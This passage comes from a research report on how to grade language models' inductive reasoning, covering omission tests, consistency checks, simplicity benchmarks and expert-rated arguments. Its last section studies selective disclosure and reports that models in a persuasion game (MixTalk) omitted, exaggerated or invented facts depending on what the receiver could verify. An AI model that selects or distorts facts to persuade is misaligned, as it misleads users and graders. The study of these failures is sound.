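High coverage also doesn't show that an argument meets the total evidence requirement. "The streets are wet, and wet streets usually mean rain, so it probably rained" contains everything a reader needs to reach that conclusion. It would get full marks for coverage even if the user had said the roofs were dry, although including that fact would make the conclusion harder to reach.

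Readers are unlikely to notice such gaps by looking for flaws in the text. *Correct but Incomplete*, by Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, examined 180 cases in which a model changed a wrong answer to the right one after the prompt included the right answer as a user's guess. Depending on the model, 90 to 100 percent of the explanations left out the guess. A single annotator judged 37 to 59 percent of these to be logically correct. The models were small, and the study doesn't show how common such omissions are in ordinary use. But it suggests that a grader needs some idea of what might be missing before reading the argument.

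### A test for omissions

The following test is an illustration with invented numbers. A buyer asks a model whether a used car will run for two years without a major repair. The model replies that it probably will, because the car has low mileage and a full service history. Call the conclusion H and the two premises E. The grader suspects that the model has left out a belief, B, that gearboxes in cars of this make and year often fail early.

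As before, B is relevant if it changes the probability of H given E. The grader asks each of these questions twenty times, with a new session every time:

1. Do gearboxes in these cars often fail early?
2. Given E, how probable is H?
3. Given E and B, how probable is H?

The sessions have to be separate because a model that has just read a question about gearboxes may consider gearboxes in its next answer. Suppose the model answers yes to question 1 nineteen times, and its average estimates for the other two questions are 80 and 55 percent. The grader then marks an omission, because the model accepts B, B lowers its estimate by 25 points, and the argument doesn't mention B.

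A useful control question replaces B with something trivial, such as the fact that the car is blue. If that also lowers the estimate by 20 points, the model is probably reacting to any extra detail. The grader also has to decide how large a change matters. Both estimates are above Swinburne's threshold of one half, so "it probably will" still holds despite the omission. But a buyer who wanted to be at least 70 percent sure would buy the car on one estimate and not on the other.

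There is a further problem, which follows from Suppes's point that a coherent person's probabilities already reflect everything she believes. If the model knows about the gearboxes and has allowed for them, its answer to question 2 will already be low. Mentioning B won't change it, and the grader will wrongly conclude that B is irrelevant. The remedy is a fourth question, which asks the model to suppose that the gearboxes are reliable. Two imaginary models might give these estimates:

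| What the question states about the gearboxes | Model that overlooked B | Model that allowed for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 56% |
| They often fail early | 55% | 55% |
| They are reliable | 82% | 82% |

Both models could have written the same argument about mileage and service history. Comparing only the top two rows would identify the model that overlooked B, but not the one that allowed for it. The second model's estimate is reasonable, but its argument is incomplete, because a buyer who relied on the stated premises would be too confident.

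The grader must also think of B before testing it. Candidates can come first from the user's message and then from reference works, and the grader could also ask another model what would count against H. Beliefs that are irrelevant separately can be relevant together, so the grader would have to test combinations too, and even twenty candidates make 190 pairs. The test can therefore reveal an omission but can't show that an argument has none.

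### Whether a model has stable beliefs

The test treats answers from other sessions as evidence of what the model believed when it wrote its argument. This would be reasonable for a person, whose beliefs about gearboxes don't usually change between conversations, but a language model's answers to the same question can change. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, models scored on average 10.3 points lower for consistency than for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 74.0 percent for consistency and 80.3 percent for accuracy.

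Repeating the questions helps distinguish a real change from random variation. If the estimates in the car example have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of twenty estimates has a standard error of about 3 points, so a drop of 25 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Asking repeatedly doesn't help if the model's answers depend on the context. A model might accept B when a mechanic asks and deny it when someone is trying to sell the car. In that case, there may be no single fact about whether it believes B. The grader could recreate the original context more closely by sending the buyer's message again and asking about gearboxes straight after the model's reply. However, the wording of the question might suggest the answer.

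A grader can avoid some of this difficulty by not requiring that the model "believes" B. If B is true and the model usually states it when asked, the model could easily have told the buyer about it. That is enough to show that the argument should have included B, but not that the model had B in mind and withheld it. The standard for the doctor was similar, since it counted what she could easily have found out about her patient's household.

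### When a later truth undoes a good step

Step-checkers designed for mathematics have a more basic problem with inductive arguments. In a proof, a later line cannot make a correct earlier line incorrect, so a checker can look for the first error and accept everything before it. In an inductive argument, every step may have been reasonable when the model took it, and the fault may be that the model did not revise an earlier step in light of a later one.

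Suppose a user says that the streets are wet, the town cleans them every Tuesday, and today is 6 October 2026. A model first infers that it rained. Later it works out that 6 October is a Tuesday, so the town has probably cleaned the streets. This undercuts the inference to rain, but ARES won't lower the score it gave that step. If the entailment model didn't take the date into account at the start, "it rained" may have scored 0.9 and stayed in the collection in nine runs out of ten. If the model now writes "so perhaps it didn't rain after all", the entailment model will usually compare this with a collection that includes "it rained", and may well reject it. ARES could therefore pass the conclusion the model should have dropped and fail the correction.

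Wang, Yang and colleagues use later steps to judge earlier ones, but they look for mistakes that were there from the start. The inference from wet streets to rain wasn't a mistake when the model made it. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a similar weakness in existing measures, which give a wrong step a low score even when the model later corrects it.

Judging steps separately can also make a strong argument look weak. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a certain employee took some missing money, and each of three independent clues is four times as likely if he took it as if he didn't. One clue alone raises the probability to 31 percent, so a checker would rightly reject "his fingerprints were on the drawer, so he took it", and the same inference from either of the other clues. Together, the three clues multiply the odds by 64, from 1:9 to 64:9, which raises the probability to 88 percent.

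Experience with training models supports this. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) reports that methods that include feedback on individual steps work well in mathematics and coding, where the logic is clear and people can verify the results, but struggle in open-ended subjects. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that models verified answers in maths and coding better by checking the steps than by looking only at the outcome. Checking the steps worked much worse for instructions such as keeping to a length limit. Judging whether evidence favours a conclusion requires considering all of the evidence, just as judging whether a text is too long requires considering the whole text.

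*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking steps explicitly wherever possible, for example by redoing the arithmetic, instead of judging whether they seem plausible. A grader can redo the calculations in an inductive argument, but can't calculate from the text alone how much low mileage reduces the risk of a breakdown.

A grader of inductive arguments should therefore also judge the case as a whole. After checking the premises and steps, the grader can collect the facts in the user's message, the premises that passed and any relevant beliefs that the model left out. Someone who hasn't seen the argument can then estimate how probable these make the conclusion. If that estimate is 55 percent and the model gave 80, the argument has a flaw even if every step passed, though the estimate itself may be wrong if the person who made it knows little about cars.

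## Grading by simplicity, consistency and expert judgement

Someone who gives the used car a 55 percent chance of lasting two years has to decide how heavily to weigh the low mileage against the weak gearboxes, and the buyer's message doesn't settle that. To grade such decisions automatically, researchers need a standard. Some prefer the simplest conclusion that fits the evidence, some check whether a model's probabilities are consistent, and some compare a model's verdicts with those of experts.

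### Rules that fit every observation

Many tests of inductive reasoning give a language model a few examples and ask for the rule behind them. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, list seventeen tests and report that most of them compare the model's answer with a single reference answer. This can be unfair, because more than one answer may be right. The sequence −1, 1, −1, 1 has the general formula (−1)ⁿ, but cos(nπ) is equally correct. They propose running the model's rule on each observation instead and calculating

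observation coverage = observations the rule gets right / all observations.

A rule that gets three out of five right scores 0.6. (This is unrelated to the coverage of stated reasoning, which concerns what a reader needs in order to reach the model's answer.)

The two formulas agree for every whole number n, so a grader doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters when rules fit the same observations but make different predictions, as they did for the series 1, 3, 5, 7, where the next number could be 9, 11 or 2. All three rules have full observation coverage. Observation coverage measures how well a rule fits the evidence so far, but an inductive argument goes beyond that evidence.

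Rules can even tie when one of them is useless. Amy, Sally and Polly are cute cats. "All cats are cute" explains all three observations, and so does the list "Amy is cute, Sally is cute, Polly is cute", which only repeats them.

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, built a test called INABHYD that separates such cases. Occam's razor is the principle that simpler theories are better, other things being equal. The test uses puzzles in which a program has hidden some rules, and it scores a set of hypotheses H by

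q(H) = average uses per hypothesis in H / average uses per hidden rule,

where a "use" is one appearance in the explanation of an observation. A set that can't explain all the observations scores 0. In the cat example, the hidden rule is "all cats are cute", which has three uses. The list has three hypotheses with one use each, so its average is 1 and it scores 1/3.

Sun and Saparov work through a larger example in which the hidden rules are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each has three uses. A rival set keeps the first two but replaces the rule about rodents with separate claims about rats (two uses) and squirrels (one use). It also adds an unnecessary claim that all cats are hairy (one use). Its five hypotheses have ten uses in total, an average of 2, compared with 3 for the hidden rules, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

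The actual puzzles use invented words such as "dalpist", so models can't rely on what they know about animals. In the hardest ones, a model gets about 47 facts and 20 observations and must find six or seven hidden rules. Without worked examples, the models explained all the observations in at least 20 percent of these puzzles but rarely found exactly the hidden rules. The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, often explained all the observations in the easier puzzles but found the hidden rules less often. Common mistakes included repeating observations as hypotheses and reversing a rule, as in "all mammals are cats".

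### Why prefer the simpler rule?

Sun and Saparov regard simpler hypotheses as more probable, but a general rule can't be more probable than the separate claims it implies. If all cats are cute, then the cats Amy, Sally and Polly are cute, so the claim about those three is at least as probable as the rule. Similarly, the rule that all rodents are mammals implies the separate claims about rats and squirrels. INABHYD gives the higher score to the stronger hypothesis, which could more easily be false.

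We have good reason to want such a hypothesis, since we can't infer anything about the next cat from the list. This makes the rule useful, but it doesn't make it more likely to be true.

The claim about probability is more plausible when two rules make conflicting predictions. Let S be "all cats are cute" and T be "cats are cute unless they were born on a Tuesday, in which case they are ugly". If none of the three cats was born on a Tuesday, both rules predict the observations E with certainty, and Bayes' theorem gives

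P(S | E) / P(T | E) = P(S) / P(T).

The observations don't change the odds between the two rules, so anyone who thinks S is more probable must have thought so before seeing the cats. Most of us did, because of what we already knew about cats and Tuesdays, and we were probably right.

Preferring simple rules is justified in INABHYD because the program generated the observations from rules without exceptions. If half of the hidden rules had exceptions, a model that always chose the simplest rule would often be wrong. This fits Norton's view that facts about a subject warrant the inferences people make about it. So a high score on invented puzzles doesn't show that preferring simplicity would help a model in medicine, where patients often have more than one illness.

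The score also depends on vocabulary. If the puzzle's language had one word for "rat or squirrel", the rival set could combine two of its hypotheses. It would then have four hypotheses with ten uses, and its score would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, even though its claims about animals would be the same. The puzzles avoid this problem by fixing the vocabulary in advance, but Goodman's "grue" example showed that it arises in ordinary inductive arguments, where the vocabulary isn't fixed.

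### Hidden rules and unintended ones

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that models that reason at length before answering were worse at finding unfamiliar rules than models that don't. They showed eight models, four of each kind, short records of play from altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em, blackjack and a dice game, and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others unfamiliar, such as one that ranks a hand of prime-numbered cards above three of a kind. Most models found the ordinary rules more than 90 percent of the time. On one unfamiliar chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65 percent of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25 percent of the time.

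Jin and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of reasoning in steps. If eₖ is the error after step k, then

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε.

Here α is how well the step addresses the problem, from −1 to 1, γ is how far the step moves the answer, and ε is random error. Ignoring ε, if γ is 0.5, a well-directed step (α = 1) halves the error and a misdirected one (α = −1) increases it by half. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to correct itself and to go wrong.

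The experiment is weaker evidence about current models than its headline result suggests. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and three of the four reasoning models were small. GPT-4o, one of the models being compared, also judged whether each stated rule matched the hidden one. A chess piece might move only three times in a record, so a model could have stated a different rule that fitted every move and still been marked wrong. In Sun and Saparov's more recent results, the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 consistently did better than Llama 3 70B, an ordinary model. The puzzles were different and Llama 3 is old, so this doesn't refute Jin and colleagues, but it suggests that reasoning at length doesn't generally harm induction.

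Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues studied models that get the right answer by an unintended rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The models had to produce a new grid and state the rule in words, and the researchers classified the rules by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that models could do very well on such puzzles by using "surface-level" shortcuts.

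Suppose the intended rule is "keep the largest shape", and in every grid the largest shape also has the colour with the highest number. (The models gave colours as numbers in their answers.) "Keep the shape with the highest number" then fits every observation, is about equally simple, and may also produce the right grid. A grader who marks it down is instead judging whether the rule matches what people would see in the puzzle. That standard is reasonable if we want a model to handle new puzzles as people do. But if the examples don't distinguish colour from size, the model hasn't ignored any evidence.

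The model stated its rule as part of its answer, separately from its chain of thought, so an unintended rule doesn't prove that the model used it to produce the grid. Mitchell still thinks the reasons matter, because people need right answers for the right reasons to trust these systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that discussing what models can do is more productive. He also claimed that models from GPT-5.5 onwards lack a fault that Apple researchers had reported, which is a different finding from Mitchell's.

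Whether it is fair to judge a model by such standards also depends on its training. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model, which has only learned to continue text, has not been optimised for correctness. It may write a wrong answer after the word "Answer", because textbooks sometimes print one and then explain the mistake. Developers give models such as o3 further training to follow instructions, so it is fair to judge whether their answers are right.

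### Probabilities that fit together

A model that called "all cats are cute" more probable than "these three cats are cute" would be breaking a law of probability. A grader can detect this without knowing anything about cats. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, use this approach in a test called ACCoRD, which covers philosophical and similar questions that have no agreed answers. They might ask a model for the probability of a claim A, and ask a separate instance of the same model for the probability of A and B together. The answers must satisfy

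P(A) ≥ P(A & B),

because A is true whenever both are true. ACCoRD has 18 types of constraint, some on probabilities and others on preferences. A constraint on preferences might require a model that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. Language models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints, which then went through automatic checks. The researchers checked and approved 567 of them by hand, and only these count towards the published score.

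Asking for probabilities avoids Harman's problem of the person who knows she makes mistakes. She can be fairly sure of each of her beliefs and still doubt that all of them are true, without being inconsistent.

Inconsistency guarantees that something is wrong. Suppose a model gives 80 percent for "it rained last night" and 82 percent for "it rained last night and the wind was from the west". If we measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between the estimates and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), changing both answers to 81 percent brings them closer to the truth whatever the weather was:

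| What happened | Inaccuracy of 80% and 82% | Inaccuracy of 81% and 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and a west wind | 0.0724 | 0.0722 |
| Rain without a west wind | 0.7124 | 0.6922 |
| No rain | 1.3124 | 1.3122 |

The improvement is tiny in two of the three cases, but the original answers can't be better in any of them. The test doesn't show, however, which original figure was the worse estimate. Some inconsistencies will also be accidental. If a model's estimates average 60 percent for A and 58 percent for A and B, and each varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single pair of answers will break the rule about 44 percent of the time.

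A perfectly consistent model can still be badly wrong. A model that gives rain a probability of 2 percent, and rain with a west wind 1 percent, satisfies the rule even if the streets and roofs are soaking wet. If it did rain with a west wind, its answers have an inaccuracy of 1.94, far worse than the inconsistent model's. The method that Carnap rejected because it never learns from experience is also perfectly consistent.

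Researchers therefore often measure accuracy and consistency separately. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes asking a model many yes-or-no questions and counting how often its answers break rules of the form "if x is a P, then x is a Q". A model that answered yes to everything would never break such a rule, but it would wrongly answer yes when asked whether a sparrow is a fish. Accuracy is harder to measure for the questions in ACCoRD, because there is no agreed list of answers to compare with the model's. Cooper and colleagues make the more modest claim that inconsistency on a set of questions is a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default.

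### Experts who rate objections

Most of the same researchers had already addressed the lack of agreed answers differently, by asking experts to rate arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or an accepted method of finding it, but people can make progress by debating arguments. They hold that an argument about such a question is easier to evaluate than its conclusion, and easier still when the argument appears in context.

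Their example is utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should maximise total well-being. We may not know whether it is true, but we can see that an objection to how it handles infinite amounts of well-being is sensible if its defender hasn't considered that case, and nearly irrelevant if the defender has limited the theory to finite cases. People who disagree about utilitarianism could agree about both judgements.

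The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short or long texts that defend a position, together with objections to them. By August 2026 it had 1,461 objections to 560 texts, and 2,140 ratings. A researcher called Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the objections. Raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on

- centrality: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false;
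- strength: how far the objection refutes those claims;
- correctness: how much of what the objection says is true;
- clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning;
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the criticism;
- single issue: whether it keeps to one point;
- overall: how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality times strength measures how far an objection should lower the confidence of a reader who had found the position compelling. In this report's terms, it measures how serious a defeater the objection is. Suppose X and Y are independent claims, each 50 percent likely, and either is enough to establish Z. Z is then 75 percent likely. Refuting X lowers this to 50 percent, a reduction of one third, so the centrality of an objection to X is about 1/3. If the objection makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5. The product is 1/6, which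 matches the relative fall in the probability of Z from 75 to 62.5 percent.

The researchers use the product of centrality and strength because raters can reasonably divide a score between the two in different ways. Suppose someone objects that approval voting, in which people may vote for several candidates, fails a very important test of fairness. It does fail the test, but the test isn't important. One rater could say that the objection makes a central claim and fails to establish it (centrality 1, strength 0.1), and another that it establishes a minor claim (centrality 0.1, strength 1). The product is 0.1 in both cases.

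Some of the rubric's instructions go beyond measuring support. Raters must give no credit for appeals to authority, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets a strength of 0 as an objection to dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct. But the considered opinion of most specialists is usually some evidence, and under the total evidence requirement it should count. The rule makes sense for people who want models to contribute their own arguments, but it is a choice about what to value in an objection.

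Raters also had to decide how much background knowledge to use. For example, one position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. An objection to it assumes that an act is wrong only if it harms some particular person, and philosophers have made serious arguments against that assumption. Raters tried to weigh the objection's initial appeal against these known replies, but they didn't always agree on how much weight to give each.

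### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in LMCA is that one can infer an "ought" from an "is". Its example argument starts from the premises that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The position claims that both premises are descriptive.

An objection to this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts and Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated this objection as follows:

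| | Experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0, 0, 0.2 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The experts were right, because the first premise is about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks Bertie may marry anyone he likes can accept it, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that Aunt Dahlia does. Claude Opus 4 acknowledged that the premise describes a belief, but wrote that the belief's content implicitly introduced an "ought".

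Another objection targets the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. If she has moral beliefs, this premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. All three experts gave this objection the maximum score for strength. It is a good objection, but a philosopher could reply that the premise has moral implications only because of what Aunt Dahlia happens to believe, and that this doesn't make the premise itself a moral claim. The low rating of the objection to the first premise seems easier to defend than the perfect rating of this objection.

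Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings by adding half the difference in the overall score to smaller shares of the other differences. The shares are 0.2 for centrality times strength, 0.1 each for clarity and correctness, and 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue. Emery Cooper gave the objection to the first premise 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, and agreed with Claude Opus 4 on everything else. The distance between their ratings is therefore

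0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

This was one of the model's largest mistakes. Its average distance from the human ratings across the dataset was 0.242.

### Scores and ceilings

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA (60 percent), ACCoRD (20 percent) and DTBench (20 percent) in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. The index leaves out DTBench's 130 questions about a model's attitudes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that these questions have no objectively correct answers.

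On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Anthropic collaborated on the index, but the ratings in LMCA come mostly from researchers outside Anthropic. Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers update them as new models appear.

They estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings it has to match are noisy. They expect a perfect or nearly perfect score to be possible on the other two parts, so the ceiling for the index is about

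0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together and ignores differences in scale. If the experts rated three objections 0, 0.5 and 1 and a model rated them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation would be perfect, but the model's 0.4 for the worthless objection could mislead a user who saw only that rating.

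More reasoning hasn't always made models better judges. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared the ranking error of models with and without extended reasoning. Ranking error is how often a judge puts two objections to the same position in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the human rater scored further apart. Extended reasoning reduced the error of Claude Opus 4 from 0.099 to 0.094, but increased that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Both differences were small compared with the uncertainty. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small test of the newer Claude Opus 4.8, in which reasoning reduced the error from 0.065 to 0.050.

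### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach expert judgement to Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model. The researchers asked it to rate each objection with a digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. They then trained it on the expert ratings, penalizing small errors less than large ones.

Before training, the model rated bad objections far too highly, especially those written by language models. The researchers looked at objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower and that the model hadn't seen in training. The model's average rating was 0.72 for the 58 model-written objections and 0.62 for the 42 human-written ones. It gave 0.9 or higher to 29 percent of the model-written objections and 10 percent of the human-written ones. After training, it rated none of them 0.9 or higher.

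The untrained model may have overrated objections written in a fluent, confident style. But the way the researchers built the dataset could also explain part of the gap between the two groups. They used model judges to choose which model-written objections to include, and this favoured bad ones that such judges tend to overrate.

Lower ratings across the board can't fully explain why the trained judge gave fewer high ratings to bad objections, because training also reduced the ranking error, which depends only on the order of the ratings. The improvement held when the objections were rewritten, so the model didn't just memorise the wording of its training examples. Results for Mandarin translations were mixed, although longer training improved them in a follow-up test. The trained judge closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8. Some superficial cues might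 survive rewriting, so the experiment doesn't prove that the judge evaluates the arguments themselves.

### Soundness or the raters' taste

A model that does well on LMCA agrees with Emery Cooper and a few colleagues, who might just share a taste in arguments. To test how much the ratings depended on the rater, the researchers compared Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld on 209 objections that both had rated. Their ratings differed by 0.139 on average. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from Cooper's by 0.208.

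In a closer test, four to six people independently rated the same 52 objections and then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements. Before the discussion, individual raters' scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 on average, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. The researchers told raters to change a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed. Discussion can still produce conformity, and each person's final ratings are included in the average they are compared with. But according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the dataset includes the ratings from before and after discussion, with explanations, so other people can check what changed.

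Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views about how much detail an objection needs, but some came from different intuitions. For example, one position is that lack of money doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can. The objection is that it's hard to see how someone born without legs could be freer than someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Four raters scored the objection's strength at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, and discussion didn't resolve the difference.

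Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions substantially reduces subjectivity but can't eliminate it, and that other raters might have produced different results. Their evidence seems to support this. The best evidence for the reduction is a case in which raters agreed closely about an objection's strength though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. If they had only been rewarding conclusions they liked, they would have disagreed about its strength.

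Agreement among raters can show that a rating isn't just one person's taste, but they may all share the same taste. Ancient astronomers could have agreed closely about arguments that assumed the sun moved round the earth. The six raters had discussed many of these arguments together, and philosophers from other traditions might weigh intuitions differently. A shared taste matters less for objections like the one to Aunt Dahlia's first premise, because anyone can follow the explanation of the mistake. It is a bigger concern for ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the researchers sometimes found no concrete reason for their differences.

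If the raters share a mistake, a model that avoids it will lose marks. This isn't a serious problem while models make errors as plain as the one about Aunt Dahlia, but it will become one as their scores approach the ceiling. The researchers loosely expected LMCA scores to start doing so in about a year. We could then no longer use agreement with these raters to tell whether a new model was a better judge than they are.

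LMCA also consists mostly of arguments about questions that nobody can settle, whereas the conclusion of an ordinary inductive argument can often be checked later. For example, experts could rate arguments about whether used cars will need repairs, then check two years later which cars did. If the conclusions of the highly rated arguments were true no more often than those of the other arguments, the experts' agreement would reflect little more than shared taste.

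## Arguments selected to persuade

An arguer can mislead a grader while saying only true things, by choosing which ones to say. The text then contains no mistake for even the best grader to find. To grade such an argument, we need to know how the arguer decided what to include.

### Four heads out of how many?

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads three times in four. Someone who wants us to think it is biased tells us truthfully that she flipped it and saw four heads. The biased coin is 1.5 times as likely as the fair one to land heads on each flip (0.75 / 0.5), so four heads multiply the odds of bias by 1.5⁴, or about 5. This raises the probability that the coin is biased to about 84 percent.

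Then we learn that she flipped the coin ten times and would have reported every head. The other six flips must have been tails. Each tail is half as likely from the biased coin (0.25 / 0.5), so the odds are

1.5⁴ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.08,

and the probability of bias is only about 7 percent. She never mentioned the tails, but we could work them out from how she chose what to report.

The same report of four heads would mean something different if she had chosen in another way:

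| What she did | Probability that the coin is biased |
|---|---|
| Flipped it four times and reported every flip | 84% |
| Flipped it ten times and reported four flips picked at random | 84% |
| Flipped it ten times and would mention just four heads if she saw at least four | 55% |
| Flipped it ten times and reported every head | 7% |

Picking flips at random does no harm, because the choice doesn't depend on how the coin landed. In the third case, the report is nearly worthless, because she could probably have made it about either coin. A fair coin lands heads at least four times in ten about 83 percent of the time. A reader who thinks the first and last cases are equally likely should also end up at about 55 percent.

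We know both that she saw four heads and that she chose to tell us, so the total evidence requirement applies to both facts. A grader must therefore ask how the contents of stated reasoning were selected, even when assuming nothing about whether that reasoning is faithful.

We only have to compare how likely the arguer was to write this text if the coin was biased and if it was fair. To judge faithfulness, we would need to know more, including how she reached her own view of the coin. The omission needn't be deliberate, as with the missing base rate in the medical example. A language model might leave out the tails because the people who rated its training answers preferred confident ones.

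### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied when a suspicious reader can learn the whole truth from such an arguer. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a sales encounter in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them, but he can't misreport them, because the buyer could check or the law forbids it. He wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proves that if the salesman and the buyer both reason well, the salesman will disclose everything that bears on the purchase.

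An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose every used car has an inspection certificate with a grade from 1 to 10, all equally common, and sellers can show the certificate or hide it. If buyers assume that a car with a hidden certificate is average (5.5), sellers with a grade of 6 or more will show theirs. The hidden grades are then 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 will show theirs too. The average falls to 2, so sellers with a 3 show theirs, and so on until only sellers with a 1 have any reason to hide their certificates.

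Milgrom's general proof starts from the fact that the salesman could always disclose everything. He will therefore conceal something only if this leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would, so her estimates are never too low. They are also right on average, because she allows for how salesmen behave. This means they can't be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing anything relevant.

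The buyer needs what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. She must also be able to tell that he has left something out, which Milgrom points out means, in effect, being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reader can treat the six missing flips as tails only if she knows there were ten flips.

A seller's silence is ambiguous if the seller might have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive, and finds that some information always stays hidden. Suppose half of all cars are good and the inspection is inconclusive for one car in five. Of 100 sellers, 40 can prove that their car is good, and they do. The other 60 say nothing. Of these, 40 know that their car is bad and 20 don't know, though 10 of those 20 have a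 good car. A buyer should therefore give a silent seller's car a one in six chance of being good. That estimate is too high for sellers who are hiding a bad result and too low for those who don't know, since half of their cars are good.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman can then report the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. The woman who would mention just four heads follows the same strategy. Most readers of a chatbot's answer are in the buyer's position, since they don't want to read everything a model could say about a car.

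People are often less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld unless they got repeated feedback. The senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions.

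Both of Milgrom's conditions hold when a language model reports what is in the user's message, because a grader with the message can check for errors and omissions. They fail when the model reports what it learned in training. If the model doesn't mention gearboxes, it may have nothing bad to report about them, it may not know whether they have a problem, or it may have left the problem out.

### Language models as senders and receivers

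*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models this kind of encounter as a game called MixTalk, in which one language model tries to persuade another. The sender knows several facts, such as a job applicant's qualifications, and writes a message that can include, omit or distort them. Each fact it states slightly lowers its score. The receiver can check some of the claims, but each check lowers its own score, and the total deduction for checks can't exceed a fixed limit. It then estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender receives a penalty.

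The researchers score the sender on how much it omits and the receiver on its pessimism, meaning how far below average it estimates the omitted facts. Pessimism corresponds to the scepticism of Milgrom's buyer, but the receiver has to be pessimistic about the right fact. In one illustration, a sender making an insurance claim reports a lab test and omits the patient's risk factors. The receiver rightly becomes pessimistic about the risk factors, but it also infers from the omission that the patient's complaints must be severe, so it judges the claim too favourably.

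Five models played the game in three settings: recruitment, insurance claims and used-car listings. Models that did well as senders often did worse as receivers. Senders switched between inventing facts, exaggerating and omitting facts, depending on what the receiver could check. A grading check that catches false premises may therefore encourage models to omit facts instead. Giving receivers a written summary of the best play from earlier rounds made them harder to mislead, so at least some of the scepticism can be taught.

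### Opposed parties

If the reader can't be sceptical enough, an opponent might supply the missing evidence. Suppose a second arguer saw the same ten flips and wants us to think the coin is fair. He will report the six tails. We then have all ten results and arrive at 7 percent without having to know how many flips there were or suspect either arguer of selecting the evidence.

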